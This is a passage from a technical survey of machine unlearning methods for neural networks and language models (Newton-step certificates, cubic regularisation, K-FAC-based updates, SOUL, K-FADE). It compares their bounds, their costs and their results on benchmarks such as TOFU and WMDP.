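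The measurements that Zhang and colleagues made on a CIFAR-10 network with C = 20 fit this.

| Damping λ | Bound on the distance to the retrained network | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.2 |

Every bound is above 40. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, even the smallest bound requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 212 to each weight, while the norm of the network's entire weight vector is at most 20.

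The measured distance hardly depends on the damping. At λ = 10,000 the update barely moves the weights, so 26.2 must be close to the distance between the original and retrained networks, and updates with lighter damping got no closer to the retrained network. Two weight vectors of length 18.5 at right angles are also 26.2 apart, so the retrained network may well have ended up in an unrelated part of the ball, where no local correction could reach it.

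### Estimating the inverse by sampling

The Newton step needs the inverse of the damped Hessian. Zhang and colleagues estimate its product with the forget set's gradient by a recursion called LiSSA, based on the series

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

which holds for h between 0 and 2. To invert the coin's curvature of 24, we first divide it by a scale of 100, which gives h = 0.24. Ten terms of the series add up to 3.90 and the full series to 4.17. Dividing by 100 again gives 0.0417, which is 1/24.

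For a network, each extra term takes one multiplication of the Hessian by a vector. Conjugate gradients also use these products, but LiSSA computes each one on a fresh random sample of the retained data instead of all of it. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 rounds, which was 470 times faster than using the exact Hessian on a small MNIST network.

Sampling adds an error of its own, and the published bound on that error contained a mistake that Zhang and colleagues later corrected. The corrected term is

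(32 · √(ln(d/ρ)) · (λ + L)/(λ + λ_min) + 1/8) · LC

where d is the number of parameters, ρ the probability that the bound fails, and L the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. With a million parameters, C = 20, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it comes to about 2,600. With damping of 10 or more, every bound in the table is below 400, so those bounds can't include it.

### What the certificate presumes

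The size of the noise depends on several constants, and Zhang and colleagues measured few of them.

| Constant | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Longest allowed weight vector, C | 10, 20, 20 | Enforced during training |
| Damping, λ | 1, 200, 2,000 | Chosen by hand |
| Largest curvature | 12.1 for MNIST only | Estimated from random mini-batches |
| Smallest curvature, λ_min | 0 | Assumed |
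| Fastest change in the gradient, L | 1 | Assumed |
| Fastest change in the curvature, M | 1 | Assumed |

The one estimate of curvature, an average of 12.1 over a mini-batch, contradicts two other rows. L is an upper limit on the curvature of any single example's loss, so it can't be 1 if the average is that high. The damping λ for the MNIST network is also 1, well below the curvature it has to exceed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smaller λ still gives a valid bound, only a larger one. That is true if no direction has a curvature below −1, which follows from the assumed λ_min of 0.

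They also choose the noise first and calculate ε from it, rather than the reverse. They pick a level that keeps the network accurate, 0.01 per weight for MNIST and 0.001 for the other two. The resulting ε is between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Any procedure satisfies the definition at δ = 1. At ε = 100, the definition lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³.

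Even those figures look too favourable. With the constants in the table, the bound for the MNIST network is 220, or 22,000 standard deviations of the noise. The log ratio of two Gaussian densities that far apart averages about 240 million, and ε must be roughly that large for the guarantee to hold. Zhang and colleagues say that assuming values for the constants can make the calculated certification level imprecise.

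In the experiments, using the update to delete 1,000 images from each network was more than ten times faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10, the updated network classified 87.8% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 88.0% before the update and 82.7% after retraining. On MNIST and SVHN, the update closed a little over half of the gap between the original and retrained networks, but that gap was about one percentage point, which is within the variation between random seeds.

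Most of the change probably comes from the noise. For the SVHN network, a ResNet-18, damping of 2,000 turns the update into gradient ascent on the deleted images with a learning rate of at most 0.000007. If their average gradient had a length of 100, the update would move the weights by less than 0.001, while the noise, spread over 11 million weights, has a length of about 3.3.

Zhang and colleagues also deleted 10,000 SVHN images in ten rounds and point out that the bound doesn't grow with the number of deletions. The bound doesn't depend on the forget set, so it is 2C whether that set is one image or half the dataset.

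### Cubic regularisation in place of hand-tuned damping

Bui and colleagues looked for a way to choose the damping that adapts to each request. Their method, CureNewton, adds a cubic penalty to the quadratic approximation of the retained loss:

L(w + s) ≈ L(w) + gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs + (K/3)‖s‖³

The Hessian must not change faster than 2K per unit of distance. Under that condition the right-hand side is never below the true loss, so a step that lowers it also lowers the loss. The best step satisfies

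s = −(H + K‖s‖·I)⁻¹ g

This is a damped Newton step whose damping is K times the step's length, so the damping shortens long steps and is close to zero for short ones.

In the one-parameter example, the curvature changes by at most 6 per unit between 0 and 1, so K = 3. From 0.58, where the plain Newton step had length 42, the cubic step goes to 0.94. From 0.3, where the plain step went backwards, it goes to 0.75. Both steps end much closer to the minimum at 1.

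The length of the step appears on both sides of the equation, so the method has to search for it. Bui and colleagues use a result by Nesterov and Polyak that reduces this to a search over a single number, the damping, however many weights the network has. The search stops when the damping divided by K equals the length of the step. The developer can also use the damping to see how far the weights moved. When the researchers deleted one clothing class in several rounds, the damping fell steadily, then jumped in the last round, when they deleted the remaining images of the class.

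On the same classifier that the other repairs had destroyed, the CureNewton update had a length of 0.36. The table gives the results.

| Method | 80% of images deleted: accuracy on them | Test accuracy | One class deleted: accuracy on it | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.9% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| Retraining | 85.4% | 84.9% | 0% | 81.3% |
| Damping of 0.001 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
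| CureNewton | 86.1% | 85.2% | 1.4% | 79.2% |
| Stochastic CureNewton | 85.9% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 80.0% |

The full version took 6,355 seconds per request on this small network, while retraining took 61 seconds. The stochastic version took 36 seconds. It finds the step by gradient descent, multiplying the Hessians of random batches by vectors without ever forming the Hessian.

The method also runs on larger models. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model, to sort news articles into four topics, training only about a million added weights. They then deleted one topic in three rounds. Each round took 85 seconds, compared with 4,792 for retraining. But the final model still classified 16% of the deleted articles correctly, with large differences between runs, whereas the retrained model classified none correctly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept 17% accuracy on its deleted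 class.

The damping no longer needs tuning, but the developer still has to supply K, the maximum rate at which the Hessian can change, and nobody knows that rate for a real network. The method also moves toward a nearby minimum, so from 0.3 it approaches 1 even if the developer's retraining run would have ended at −1.

CureNewton has no certificate. Bui and colleagues leave an (ε, δ) analysis to future work. The cubic penalty guarantees that the loss falls, but a certificate needs a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights.

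### One stored vector per training example

In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fix the random seed to determine which retrained model to aim for. Their target is the network that the same training run, with the same starting weights and batch order, would have produced if one example had been missing.

The method tracks the difference between these two runs during training. Each update multiplies the difference by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the current batch. If the batch contains the deleted example, the update also adds η/|B| times that example's gradient, where |B| is the batch size. The method never inverts a Hessian, so it still works when the loss has flat directions.

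In the coin example, we start at w = 0 and take two steps of gradient descent on all 100 tosses, each 0.02 times the summed gradient. The parameter goes to 0.2000 and then 0.3003. Without one head, it goes to 0.1900 and then 0.2862. The recursion gives a difference of −0.0100 after the first step and −0.0141 after the second, both within 0.0001 of the true differences. A Newton step would have given about 0.39, which training without that head would reach only after many more steps.

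If the coin's training continues to the minimum, the recursion converges to −0.4/24, the same value the influence function gives. It therefore has the same limitation. Qiao and colleagues delete several examples by adding up the examples' vectors, and a sum of separate effects can't account for the lower curvature once many examples are gone.

After training, the developer computes and stores one vector for each training example, with as many entries as the model has weights. To delete an example, the developer adds its vector to the weights and adds noise. The vectors take up nd numbers for n examples and d weights, compared with d² for the Hessian, which saves memory if the model has more weights than the dataset has examples. But 50,000 vectors for a ResNet-18 would still fill about 2.2 terabytes. Qiao and colleagues suggest storing one vector per user instead of one per record. They also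 warn that the stored vectors are themselves a privacy risk, and propose that users keep their own and submit them with a deletion request.

Computing the vectors takes even more resources. Every training update requires a Hessian-vector product for every example, so the total is n times the number of updates. Qiao and colleagues report that deletion on a small convolutional network was 25,821 times faster than retraining, but that figure leaves out the time spent computing the vectors. Computing them took 534 seconds, while retraining for every request took about 690 seconds in total, so the method saved about a fifth of the time overall. For logistic regression, it was about three times faster overall. The advantage grows with the number of separate requests, and it disappears if the developer can collect them and retrain once.

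The method did come closer to retraining than the alternatives. After 20% of the images were deleted one at a time, with ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, the convolutional network reached 91.5% test accuracy, about two points below retraining. The exact Newton step, with damping of 0.01, was ten points below. For logistic regression, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the new method lost 0.25 points and the Newton step lost 1.5.

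But the guarantee for networks is weak. The bound on the error shrinks during training if every update shrinks the differences between runs, which requires positive curvature in every direction. At a learning rate of 0.05, a difference along a direction with curvature −1 grows by 5% per update, which multiplies it by about two million over 300 updates. Qiao and colleagues write that they know of no popular non-convex learning problem that meets all the conditions of their theorem. Their algorithm also scales the noise to the actual error, which a developer can't know without the retrained model.

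### Forget sets that differ from the rest

Most of these tests delete random examples, but real deletion requests come in clusters. A privacy law may prompt many people in one region to ask for erasure, or a developer may remove a whole category of sensitive data. The retained data then have a different distribution from the original training set.

In the coin example, deleting 18 heads and 12 tails removes 30 tosses but leaves the share of heads at 60%, so the trained parameter is already correct. Deleting 30 heads instead makes tails more likely than heads, and the Newton step misses the retrained value by far more than it does after a single deletion. The Newton step's accuracy depends on how far the minimum moves, and a biased deletion moves it much further than a random one of the same size.

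Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, tested the method of Zhang and colleagues by deleting increasingly unrepresentative sets of CIFAR-10 images. The gap in test accuracy between the updated and the retrained network widened as the sets became less representative. Guo and Cao attribute this to excessive noise, but a less accurate Newton step seems the likelier cause, because the bound that sets the noise in that method doesn't depend on the forget set.

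Their remedy replaces the single step with a series of Newton steps. Each step is limited to a trust region, the area around the current weights where the quadratic approximation is reliable. After each step, the method compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted one. If the actual fall is too small, it rejects the step and tries again with a smaller region.

| Data | Method | Retrained accuracy | Unlearned accuracy | Gap |
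|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single damped step | 96.8% | 92.6% | 4.2 |
| MNIST | Trust region | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single damped step | 78.4% | 69.2% | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trust region | 76.8% | 73.6% | 3.2 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller partly because the retrained networks differ between the methods. The unlearned network is still 4.5 points more accurate in absolute terms. An attack that tries to tell deleted images from unseen ones performed about equally well against both methods.

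Guo and Cao cap the length of each step at the length of the gradient divided by L, the largest local curvature. Standard gradient descent takes steps of exactly that length, so the cap removes the Newton step's main advantage, its long strides in flat directions. Their bound on the distance to the retrained model reflects this:

distance ≤ √(2/μ) · (1 − cμ/L)^(T/2) · √(f(w₀) − f(ŵ))

Here T is the number of steps, μ is the smallest curvature along the path, c is a constant of at most 1, and f(w₀) − f(ŵ) is the excess loss at the start. If μ = L/1000 and c = 1, halving the bound takes about 1,400 steps.

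The bound also requires μ to be positive, so it assumes that the damped loss is convex along the whole path. The damping penalizes large weights, which moves the minimum that the steps approach. If retraining would put the network in a different valley of the loss, the steps still cannot reach the retrained network.

Developers may also no longer have the original training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) takes the Hessian from a surrogate dataset, subtracts the forget set's share and adds more noise the further the surrogate's distribution is from the original's. With all constants equal to 1 and 100 of 100,000 examples deleted, a 10% difference between the distributions raises the bound on the residual from 0.000002 to about 0.0002. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, and the guarantee is weaker when developers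 have to estimate the distance between the distributions, as they usually do.

### Certifying by noisy fine-tuning

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) do not use a Newton step. They object that earlier certificates for networks require a smooth loss, which rules out common activation functions, and that the method of Zhang and colleagues also requires knowing the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a unique best model. Their own certificate assumes nothing about the loss.

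The method first shrinks the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer. It then fine-tunes on the retained data for T steps. Each step shortens the gradient to length C₁ if it is longer, updates the weights with learning rate γ and adds fresh Gaussian noise. The developer then fine-tunes normally, without noise, which can't weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the forget set.

The certificate compares this procedure with the same procedure starting from a network that never saw the deleted data. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can push the runs apart by at most 2γC₁. Noise from all the steps helps to hide the total, so no single step has to cover it alone. The variance required per step is

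σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The developer chooses all the constants in this formula. A penalty on large weights reduces the noise further because it pulls the two runs together. In the experiments, Koloskova and colleagues calculated the noise with a tighter version of the formula.

The experiments used networks with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a random 10% of the training data deleted. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of the alternatives adds all the noise at once, and another shortens the weight vector instead of the gradient at every step.

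| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Shortened gradients | Shortened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving falls from up to half of the epochs at a target accuracy of 30% to about a quarter at 50%. Retraining is still the best choice for a developer who wants the most accurate network and has enough time.

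The guarantee limits how much the method can save. The formula doesn't depend on how similar the two starting networks are, so the certificate holds for any two networks in the ball, including one whose weights are all zero. If fine-tuning after the noisy steps reaches 40% accuracy within ten epochs almost every time, then at ε = 1 the same procedure starting from all-zero weights must do so at least about 37% of the time. The noisy steps can therefore preserve very little of what the original network learned.

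In one CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues describe, the penalty on large weights halved the weight vector at each of 30 noisy steps, shrinking the original weights to less than a billionth of their size. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight and a total length of about 40. Accuracy fell almost to zero and then overtook retraining within about one epoch. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that the network kept useful information. It might also be explained by a random starting point that happens to suit the task, and starting the noisy steps from an untrained network would settle the question.

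The same reasoning applies to the certificate of Zhang and colleagues, whose bound also covers the whole ball. They add far less noise than ε = 1 requires, which keeps the network accurate but loses the guarantee. Koloskova and colleagues keep the guarantee, but the network loses its accuracy, and restoring it takes most of a retraining run. A method can avoid this tradeoff only with a proof that the original and retrained models are close together. Existing proofs establish this for convex models but not for neural networks.

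Even with pretrained features, unlearning was only slightly faster than retraining. Koloskova and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images, replaced its last layer with a three-layer classifier and deleted data only from that classifier. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 9 epochs, while retraining took 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, unlearning reached 60% after 32 epochs and retraining took 34. A version trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

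Koloskova and colleagues say the number of parameters is the main obstacle to scaling the method. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight, the noise vector for a full ResNet-18 would have a norm above 800. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes adding the noise to one subspace of the weights at a time instead of to the whole network at once.

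## Kronecker-factored curvature on language models

In a network of 20,000 weights, the noise needed to hide a deletion reduces accuracy so much that restoring it takes most of the computation of a retraining run, and language models have billions of weights. Researchers who take Newton-type steps on language models leave out the noise and try to make the step more accurate. Gu and colleagues' Fisher removal captured interactions only within blocks of 48 weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) estimates interactions across a whole layer, which can have millions of weights, and stores them in two small matrices.

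### Two small matrices for one layer

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed K-FAC to train networks faster. Take a linear layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, and let u be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and its gradient is uᵢaⱼ. The Fisher matrix entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of uᵢuₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC splits that average in two:

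E[uᵢuₖ · aⱼaₗ] ≈ E[uᵢuₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]

The averages E[aⱼaₗ] form a matrix A, the covariance of the inputs (without subtracting the mean). The averages E[uᵢuₖ] form a matrix S, the covariance of the output gradients. Multiplying every entry of A by every entry of S gives the layer's approximate curvature, the Kronecker product A ⊗ S.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The table shows what a developer would have to store for it, at four bytes per number.

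| Form of the curvature | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 petabytes |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes |
| K-FAC, two factors | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes |
| K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues | 50.3 million | 201 megabytes |

The inverse is just as compact, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. To apply it, the developer arranges the layer's gradient as a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes

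S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

Inverting the two factors takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, and inverting the full block would take about 5 × 10²¹.

Martens and Grosse call the split into two averages a major approximation and don't expect it to be exact under any realistic assumptions. On a small digit classifier with 20 units per hidden layer, the approximation reproduced the coarse pattern of the true Fisher matrix. They draw the labels from the model's own predictions, which avoids a problem the empirical Fisher has when a network has memorised its labels. The simplest version of K-FAC also ignores all interactions between layers, so it has the error of any block approximation.

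### What the eigenvalue correction repairs

The split is inaccurate when the size of the inputs is correlated with the size of the gradients. Suppose a layer has a single weight and sees two examples, with squared inputs of 1 and 9 and squared output gradients of 9 and 1. The true curvature is the average of 1 × 9 and 9 × 1, which is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25. The step is then only 36% as long as it should be. If the large input comes with the large gradient instead, the true curvature is 41, and the step is 1.6 times as long as it should be.

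*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) corrects this with a method called EK-FAC. The eigenvectors of A and S define as many directions in the layer's weight space as there are weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one in another pass over the data. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value, 9 or 41.

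George and colleagues prove that the corrected matrix is at least as close to the true one as K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They add that the resulting step is not necessarily closer to the true step. The sum depends mostly on the largest curvatures, but the step uses the matrix's inverse, which magnifies errors in the smallest.

EK-FAC scales to large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters to find which training texts had influenced a response. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it the same way for models that handle both images and text.

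It is less clear that these estimates predict the effects of retraining. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. For four models with one to seven billion parameters, they deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples, or doubled their weight, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour far more than rewriting random ones, so the ranking did find examples that mattered. But the estimates failed to predict the effect of deletion, which unlearning requires.

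### SOUL: a diagonal estimate over many steps

The first second-order methods for language models avoided matrices of this kind. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, found that a single influence-function update barely affected Llama-2-7B, lowering its accuracy on the questions it should forget from 85.25% to 84.25%. They replaced the single update with many small ones, using an optimiser called Sophia. Each update changes the weights by

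η · clip( m / max(γh, ε), 1 )

where m is a running average of the gradient, h is a running average of its squared entries, and η is the learning rate. The clipping limits the ratio for each weight to between −1 and 1. The method moves uphill on the forget set's loss and downhill on the retained data's. Here h serves as a diagonal estimate of the curvature.

Their main test was TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors and then made to forget some of them. Jia and colleagues unlearned 400 questions about 20 authors, a tenth of the set, in five passes. They compared Sophia with AdamW, the usual first-order optimiser, on several forget objectives. These included gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained data, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples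 of bad answers.

| Objective and optimiser | Accuracy, questions to forget | Accuracy, retained questions | Membership attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 85.75% | 0.79 |
| Gradient difference, AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference, Sophia | 10.25% | 72.25% | 0.22 |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% | 0.31 |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 81.25% | 0.23 |

Sophia made a large difference to the first objective and almost none to NPO. Each run took 30 to 35 minutes with either optimiser.

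The attack guesses whether a text was in the training data, and random guessing scores 0.5. Jia and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting, but an attacker who reverses the guesses turns 0.22 into 0.78, about as good as the 0.79 before unlearning, and can still distinguish the deleted questions. After gradient difference with Sophia, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors with rows of brackets.

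In another test, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter books and then removed 200 passages. Before unlearning, the overlap between the model's continuations and the books was 3.5 on a standard scale. Gradient difference reduced it to 0.42 with Sophia, compared with 0.63 without Sophia. Sophia also helped reduce toxic replies by the same model when the objective was to train refusals, but it had no effect with gradient difference.

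The curvature estimate may have contributed little to these results. With the published settings, γ = 0.04 and ε = 0.00001, the term γh exceeds ε only for weights whose typical gradient is above about 0.016. A gradient of length 10, spread over seven billion weights, has entries of about 0.0001. If the code follows the published formula, most weights take a clipped gradient step that doesn't use the curvature estimate, and the advantage over AdamW may come mainly from the different step lengths.

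### One Gauss-Newton step

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses K-FAC and EK-FAC to take far fewer steps. Its method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set as much as possible for a fixed change in the model's predictions on retained text. The method measures this change as the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for the next token (a word or word fragment).

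For a small change s in the weights, the divergence is approximately ½ sᵀGs. It has no first-order term because it is at its minimum, zero, when the weights stay where they are. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Hessian of the loss when we treat the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights. For a language model's usual loss it equals the Fisher matrix. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the best step is

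s = α · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

The square root in the denominator fixes the predicted divergence at α²/2, whatever the forget set.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1 on the retained text, and the forget loss has gradient (1, 1). Plain gradient ascent moves both weights equally and, at α = 0.1, can raise the forget loss by 0.020 before it reaches the limit on changes in predictions. Within the same limit, the Gauss-Newton step moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first and raises the forget loss by 0.100. Certified methods need the most noise in flat directions, but here the method can use those directions to raise the forget loss with little effect on retained text. A direction can also look flat because the retained sample is too small or too narrow.

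This is the Newton step for deleting the forget set, except that its length differs and G replaces the Hessian. McKinney and colleagues therefore estimate G on the retained data alone. When they included the forget set, the updates did more damage to other behaviour. The two factors stay the same size however much text they summarise, so every step can use information from millions of tokens, while gradient difference uses only a small batch of retained text at a time.

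They use the ordinary training loss as the forget loss to imitate retraining, and the negative log-odds of the next token, −ln(p / (1 − p)), to suppress a kind of output. If the model gives a memorised token a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 0.01 for the ordinary loss and 1 for the log-odds. The log-odds gradient therefore stays large on the texts that the model knows best.

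G still needs damping because it is close to singular. McKinney and colleagues add between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁸ to the curvature, whereas Gu and colleagues added 1. Because of the normalisation, changing the damping alters the step's direction but not its overall scale, so the developer can tune α separately. When the method takes several steps, it splits the forget set equally among them and re-estimates the curvature at each step. It changes only the feed-forward layers, which hold 52% of the weights in Mistral-7B.

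### Suppressing knowledge of bioweapons and hacking

The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and it supplies related documents as forget sets. McKinney and colleagues took eight EK-FAC steps on Zephyr-7B, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, and updated only layers 3 to 6. The retained text was 4,000 passages from Wikipedia, plus 4,000 harmless cybersecurity passages for the last four steps. The run fit on one graphics card.

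They compared the result with two earlier methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget documents, and ELM trains the model towards harmless, fluent text. Random guessing scores 25% on the questions.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency, out of 10 | Divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
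| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods suppress the knowledge about equally. K-FADE's advantage is that its average KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions (last column) is a little over half of RMU's. The curvature estimate used none of these instructions.

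That figure is still far above what the formula predicts. Even if all eight steps had pointed in the same direction, the predicted divergence on the retained text would be about 0.0004. The comparison is rough, because instructions differ from Wikipedia passages and a few ruined answers raise the average, but it shows that α can't serve as a limit on side effects. Asked how a virus enters a host cell, a school biology question, the unlearned model repeated the word "Ant". ELM failed on a different subject, giving nonsensical answers about simple computer programs.

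### Forgetting fictitious authors

McKinney and colleagues could compare K-FADE with a retrained model on TOFU, because retraining there means repeating only a short fine-tuning run. The benchmark's forget quality score is based on how likely a model is to give the true answer relative to similar false ones. A statistical test compares the distribution of these relative likelihoods with the retrained model's. The score is the test's p-value, so a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

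Jia and colleagues had used the same name for a different score, one minus the p-value of a test comparing a model's preferences on the forget set with its preferences on the retained data. SOUL with gradient difference scored a perfect 1.00 by that measure. When McKinney and colleagues reran it and compared it with the retrained model, it scored about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after forgetting a tenth of the authors. Utility combines nine measures of how well the model handles everything else, and the last two columns show how much its answers overlap with the true ones. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

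| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE, one step | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

K-FADE is the only method here that the test doesn't distinguish from retraining. It also had the highest forget quality when 5% of the authors had to be forgotten, 0.87 against 0.63 for SimNPO. But it matches retraining only on that statistic. On the authors the model should remember, overlap falls to 0.52 after K-FADE, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. When asked which genre a forgotten author writes in, the model after K-FADE repeated variations on the author's name, while the retrained model gave a fluent but wrong answer, horror instead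 of geology.

The reported result uses the step size α that gave the highest product of forget quality and utility in a search between 0.0025 and 0.011. Calculating forget quality requires a retrained model, so a developer without one would have to choose α in some other way and might not get as close to the result of retraining. SSSE had the same difficulty with its scale factor.

A further test on the smaller model Phi-1.5 compared the curvature estimates while keeping the forget objective and the rest of the procedure the same. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. A diagonal estimate eventually reached a high forget quality too, but it changed the retained predictions much more on the way. This is the clearest evidence that interactions within a layer matter for language models.

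Fitting EK-FAC on all the retained data took about as long as retraining. Fitting K-FAC, or EK-FAC on 900 examples, was faster and took about as long as SimNPO. This comparison puts K-FADE at a disadvantage, because retraining on a few thousand short questions takes little time. Developers can also store the curvature and reuse it for later requests or to try several step sizes. On models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size.

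### Relearning after 200 steps

McKinney and colleagues then tried to restore the suppressed knowledge in Zephyr-7B. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps, with eight texts per step, on Wikipedia passages, harmless biology papers or a small part of the biology forget set. Nearly all of the lost accuracy on the biology questions returned. The RMU and ELM models recovered fully even after training on Wikipedia passages. K-FADE held up better against fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages, but not on the biology papers.

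A model that had never learned the biology could hardly pick it up from 1,600 passages of general text, so the knowledge must have survived in those models' weights. McKinney and colleagues conclude that K-FADE doesn't protect models whose weights are public.

It can still help a developer who keeps control of the weights. If customers fine-tune an unlearned model through an online service, the developer can save the weight change from unlearning and add it to each customer's model at the end, without re-estimating the curvature. This lowered the biology score again, even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's saved update worked better than RMU's or ELM's.

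### No retrained model, no noise, no guarantee

The WMDP experiment has no retrained model to compare with. Nobody knows which documents Zephyr-7B learned its virology from. The retained set is a few thousand passages instead of the rest of the training data, so training on it alone would not produce a useful model. Retraining on a filtered version of the original data would take a full training run, and the result would depend on what the filter removed.

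K-FADE and SOUL add no noise and have no (ε, δ) certificate. McKinney and colleagues say they don't know how much error comes from treating the network as linear or how far training was from a minimum. They also exclude cases where people withdraw their own records, which certified removal was designed to handle. Instead, the developer decides what the model should stop producing, and the only way to tell whether the method worked is to test the model's behaviour.

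*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) points out that unlearning requests usually name a work or a behaviour, while an algorithm needs particular texts to update on. The choice of these texts, the forget set, affects both how hard the unwanted material is to extract and what else the model loses. The same forget set damaged different abilities under three unlearning methods, so a developer has to choose the texts and the method together.

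K-FAC can also remove memorised text without a forget set. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses the factors to decide which components of the weights to remove. In language models, removing these components suppressed a broader range of memorised passages than a method that trains on known examples. In an image model trained with 10% wrong labels, it reduced recall of the wrong labels from over 80% to 3.5%, and the model usually gave the correct label instead. Choosing which layers to edit still required some known memorised examples.

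## How close the shortcuts come to retraining: comparisons and audits

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, using different data and different measures of success. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, tested three methods in the same way. They trained logistic regression models on six datasets, deleted part of the data and compared each updated model with a retrained one.

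### Three updates on linear models

Two of the methods, Influence and Fisher, take a Newton step with the exact Hessian of the retained data. Influence is the update of Guo and colleagues, which uses the gradient of the deleted examples and relies on a random term in the training loss. Fisher is the noisy Newton step of Golatkar and colleagues. It recomputes the gradient on the retained data, then updates the weights and adds noise shaped by F^(−1/4), where F is the Fisher matrix. This step failed on deep networks but works here because the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian for logistic regression.

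DeltaGrad, the third method, saves the weights and the gradient at every training step. After a deletion, it replays the training run without the deleted examples, computing exact gradients only at the start and then at intervals, for example every 50 steps. In between, it estimates the gradients from the saved ones. It adds noise of the same scale to every weight.

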